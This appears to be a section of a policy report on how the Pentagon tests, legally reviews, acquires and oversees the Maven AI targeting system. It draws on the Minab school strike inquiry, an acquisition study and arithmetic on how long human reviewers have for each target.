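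Much less is public about whether the system gets things right.

- Test results: Stanley said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense reports no results. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran.
- Error rates: Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. No newer rates appear to be public.
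- Legal review: the Pentagon does not appear to have published one for Maven.
- Operator training: DefenseScoop carries an Army photograph of an officer at a Maven class in February 2026. The syllabus and any pass mark are not public.
- Incident inquiries: reporters have described parts of an inquiry into a strike on a school, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by September.

The 60 per cent figure measures how well an older version of the software recognised objects before anyone had reviewed the labels, not the share of strikes that hit the right target. It combines different mistakes, such as overlooking a truck and calling a tractor a tank, which have very different consequences.

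A list of the conditions in which Maven misses vehicles would help an opponent hide its vehicles, so the Pentagon has reason to keep good results secret as well as bad ones. These gaps therefore don't show that the Pentagon tested Maven badly.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Several things had gone wrong, and each would need a different remedy.

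Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from a Defense Intelligence Agency record that still listed the school as part of the military base next door, The New York Times (2026) reported. The building had once belonged to the base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. By February 2026 anyone could see from public satellite images that it was a school, according to Just Security.

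An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note, and their systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for this.

Human judgement failed too. Officers reportedly didn't check the record against current images. Senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to the CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

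There is no public evidence that a model misread a picture of the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. However, Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation of the unreleased Pentagon review, which listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline goes further than those findings, because people can rely too much on software that is working as designed.

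An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the problem. Testers who used the Defense Intelligence Agency's records as the answer key would have marked the software correct for listing the school as a military building. To catch the error, they would have needed new labels from analysts looking at recent images. Retraining the detector wouldn't have corrected the record. A better safeguard would be to show when someone last verified each target, and to block approval if that was too long ago.

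Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Investigators had started work in March and interviewed service members, but the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

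### Legal reviews and the autonomy directive

Governments also have lawyers review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review before the department acquires a weapon.

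The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target. They need a description of the weapon and its intended use, and test results on its accuracy and effects. Such a review would not have protected the school, because a lawful missile can still hit the wrong building. Commanders have to judge the legality of each target separately.

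Software that ranks targets is harder to classify. It doesn't injure anyone directly, but a lawyer could call it a new means or method of warfare because it changes how forces choose whom to attack. The Pentagon's rule covers weapons and weapon systems, which makes it easier to argue that the rule doesn't require a legal review of decision-support software.

Autonomous weapons face an additional check under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon hasn't clearly defined.

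The directive requires senior officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon twice, unless an exemption applies, and the second review requires more evidence than the first. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop".

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
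| Before formal development | A design that allows human judgement and limits where and for how long the weapon can act; a test plan; a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | Results from realistic tests; a clear interface; training and procedures for operators; a full legal review |

The 2023 version of the directive added a flowchart and a working group, which turned a vague process into one officials could follow, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, and urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and be open about its reviews.

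Maven probably doesn't need this senior review because, as officials describe it, a person selects each target and a separate weapon strikes it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the definitions would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. How the definitions apply also depends on how people use the software in practice. If an officer approves every suggestion without looking at it, the software has effectively selected the targets, even though the officer's name is in the log.

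The update that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 still doesn't appear to be public. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law. It would also require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

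### A targeting programme on paper

Even if Maven falls outside the weapon reviews, the Pentagon still has to buy and maintain it. Most new military software goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In the planning phase, a programme office writes strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software. It then delivers the software in short cycles.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, a June 2026 study, takes an imaginary programme called Targeting AI through the planning phase. The programme combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front line, where connections are unreliable. The study also takes an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps, which helps to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the acquisition pathway.

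The study divides the work into five episodes and rates the guidance for each one as explicit, partial or absent.

| Episode | Rating for Targeting AI | What is missing from the guidance | Why flight planning is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and rights | Partial | Required records of the data's origin, label quality and versions | The data already have known owners |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is available, but mostly in supplementary documents | Ordinary software tests are enough |
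| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings | Ordinary version control is enough |
| Maintenance and updates | Partial | Triggers for retraining or renewed approval when performance falls | Updates rarely require full retesting |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review to confirm that people can override the system | Operators can check a route against known inputs |

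None of the five is rated "absent". The Pentagon has policies on all these subjects, but it hasn't consistently built them into the documents and reviews that programme offices must complete. An office can write its own triggers for retraining if it knows to ask for them. Otherwise, the contractor may decide when to retrain, or staff may treat a new model as a routine software update. That risk is greater when a department is changing suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced AI for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

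Without a record linking the release to its data and model, investigators might also be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from poisoned training data, a compromised model or an ordinary coding fault.

The researchers propose a branch of the pathway for AI, with several additions to the documents that programmes already write:

- a data annex with rules for training and evaluation datasets
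- set triggers for monitoring, retraining, restoring an earlier version and seeking new approval
- a record linking data versions to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training
- required content on human oversight.

They also want officials to consider lessons from earlier programmes at set review points.

These changes would show an auditor where to look, but extra documents can cause delay. Defense One reports that Stanley said in September that getting from an announcement to permission to operate on Pentagon networks could already take 18 months. He was trying out AI to speed up approvals. Some of the proposed records need not add much time. For example, the tools that assemble a software release could automatically record which model and data went into it.

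One researcher, who has experience of defence acquisition, assigned all the study's ratings, so there is no measure of whether a second person would agree. Two raters could easily disagree about testing. Much of the advice on testing AI is outside the core guidance, as is the advice on human oversight, yet testing is rated explicit and oversight partial. The ratings differ because every programme must write a test strategy but none has to write an oversight plan. A stricter rater might still call both partial.

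The researchers also compiled their list of documents in November 2025, before the Pentagon's January strategy and NSPM-11. They examined only planning, not a real programme. Their results show where an office would have to fill gaps itself, but not whether the office in charge of Maven has done so.

### How long a reviewer has

A day has 86,400 seconds. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would therefore have 86 seconds for each. The number of reviewers on duty in the Iran campaign does not appear to be public, but the time grows in proportion to it:

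seconds per target = 86,400 × reviewers on duty ÷ (targets per day × people who must check each target)

The table assumes that one person checks each target. The middle column uses the 38-day campaign's average of about 342 targets a day. The last column uses 5,000 a day, a pace Kane and Chaudhry take from a book on Project Maven.

| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 targets a day | 342 a day | 5,000 a day |
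|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3½ hours | 14 minutes |

Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes, including a look at a recent image. Checking 1,000 targets a day would require 11 reviewers on duty at all times, or 33 people in three eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check each target separately, it would require 63. The US military could find that many people, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the reviews were superficial. But the Army's exercise cell of 20 could spend less than ten minutes on each target, even if its members did nothing else.

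Actual review times could be shorter or longer than these averages. If reviewers rejected half of the proposals, they had to check 2,000 to approve 1,000, and a single reviewer would have had 43 seconds for each. But staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war, when they had weeks. An early review is only useful if someone checks the target again for changes before the strike.

More time doesn't guarantee a better review either. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people may defer to a model that gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. To tell a real review from routine approval, an auditor would need logs that show:

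- when each reviewer opened the target's file and made a decision, and how many other files were open
- which images and records the reviewer looked at, and how old they were
- what the software displayed, including its ranking, any warnings and the model version
- which targets reviewers rejected or changed, and why
- who the reviewers were, what training they had and how long they had been on duty.

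No single entry would be enough to show whether a reviewer was careful. A file may stay open for 14 minutes while the reviewer deals with something else. A reviewer who approves 199 of 200 targets may be careless, or may have received a very good list. The auditor could ask a separate team to review a random 100 of those targets without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If that team rejected ten, the first reviewer should probably have rejected about 20 of the 200 instead of one.

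Supervisors could also plant false targets in an exercise, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures attention more directly than timing their reviews, though people may be more careful in an exercise than at the end of a wartime night shift. For the Minab strike, the most useful log entry would record whether anyone opened a recent image of the building before approving the coordinates.
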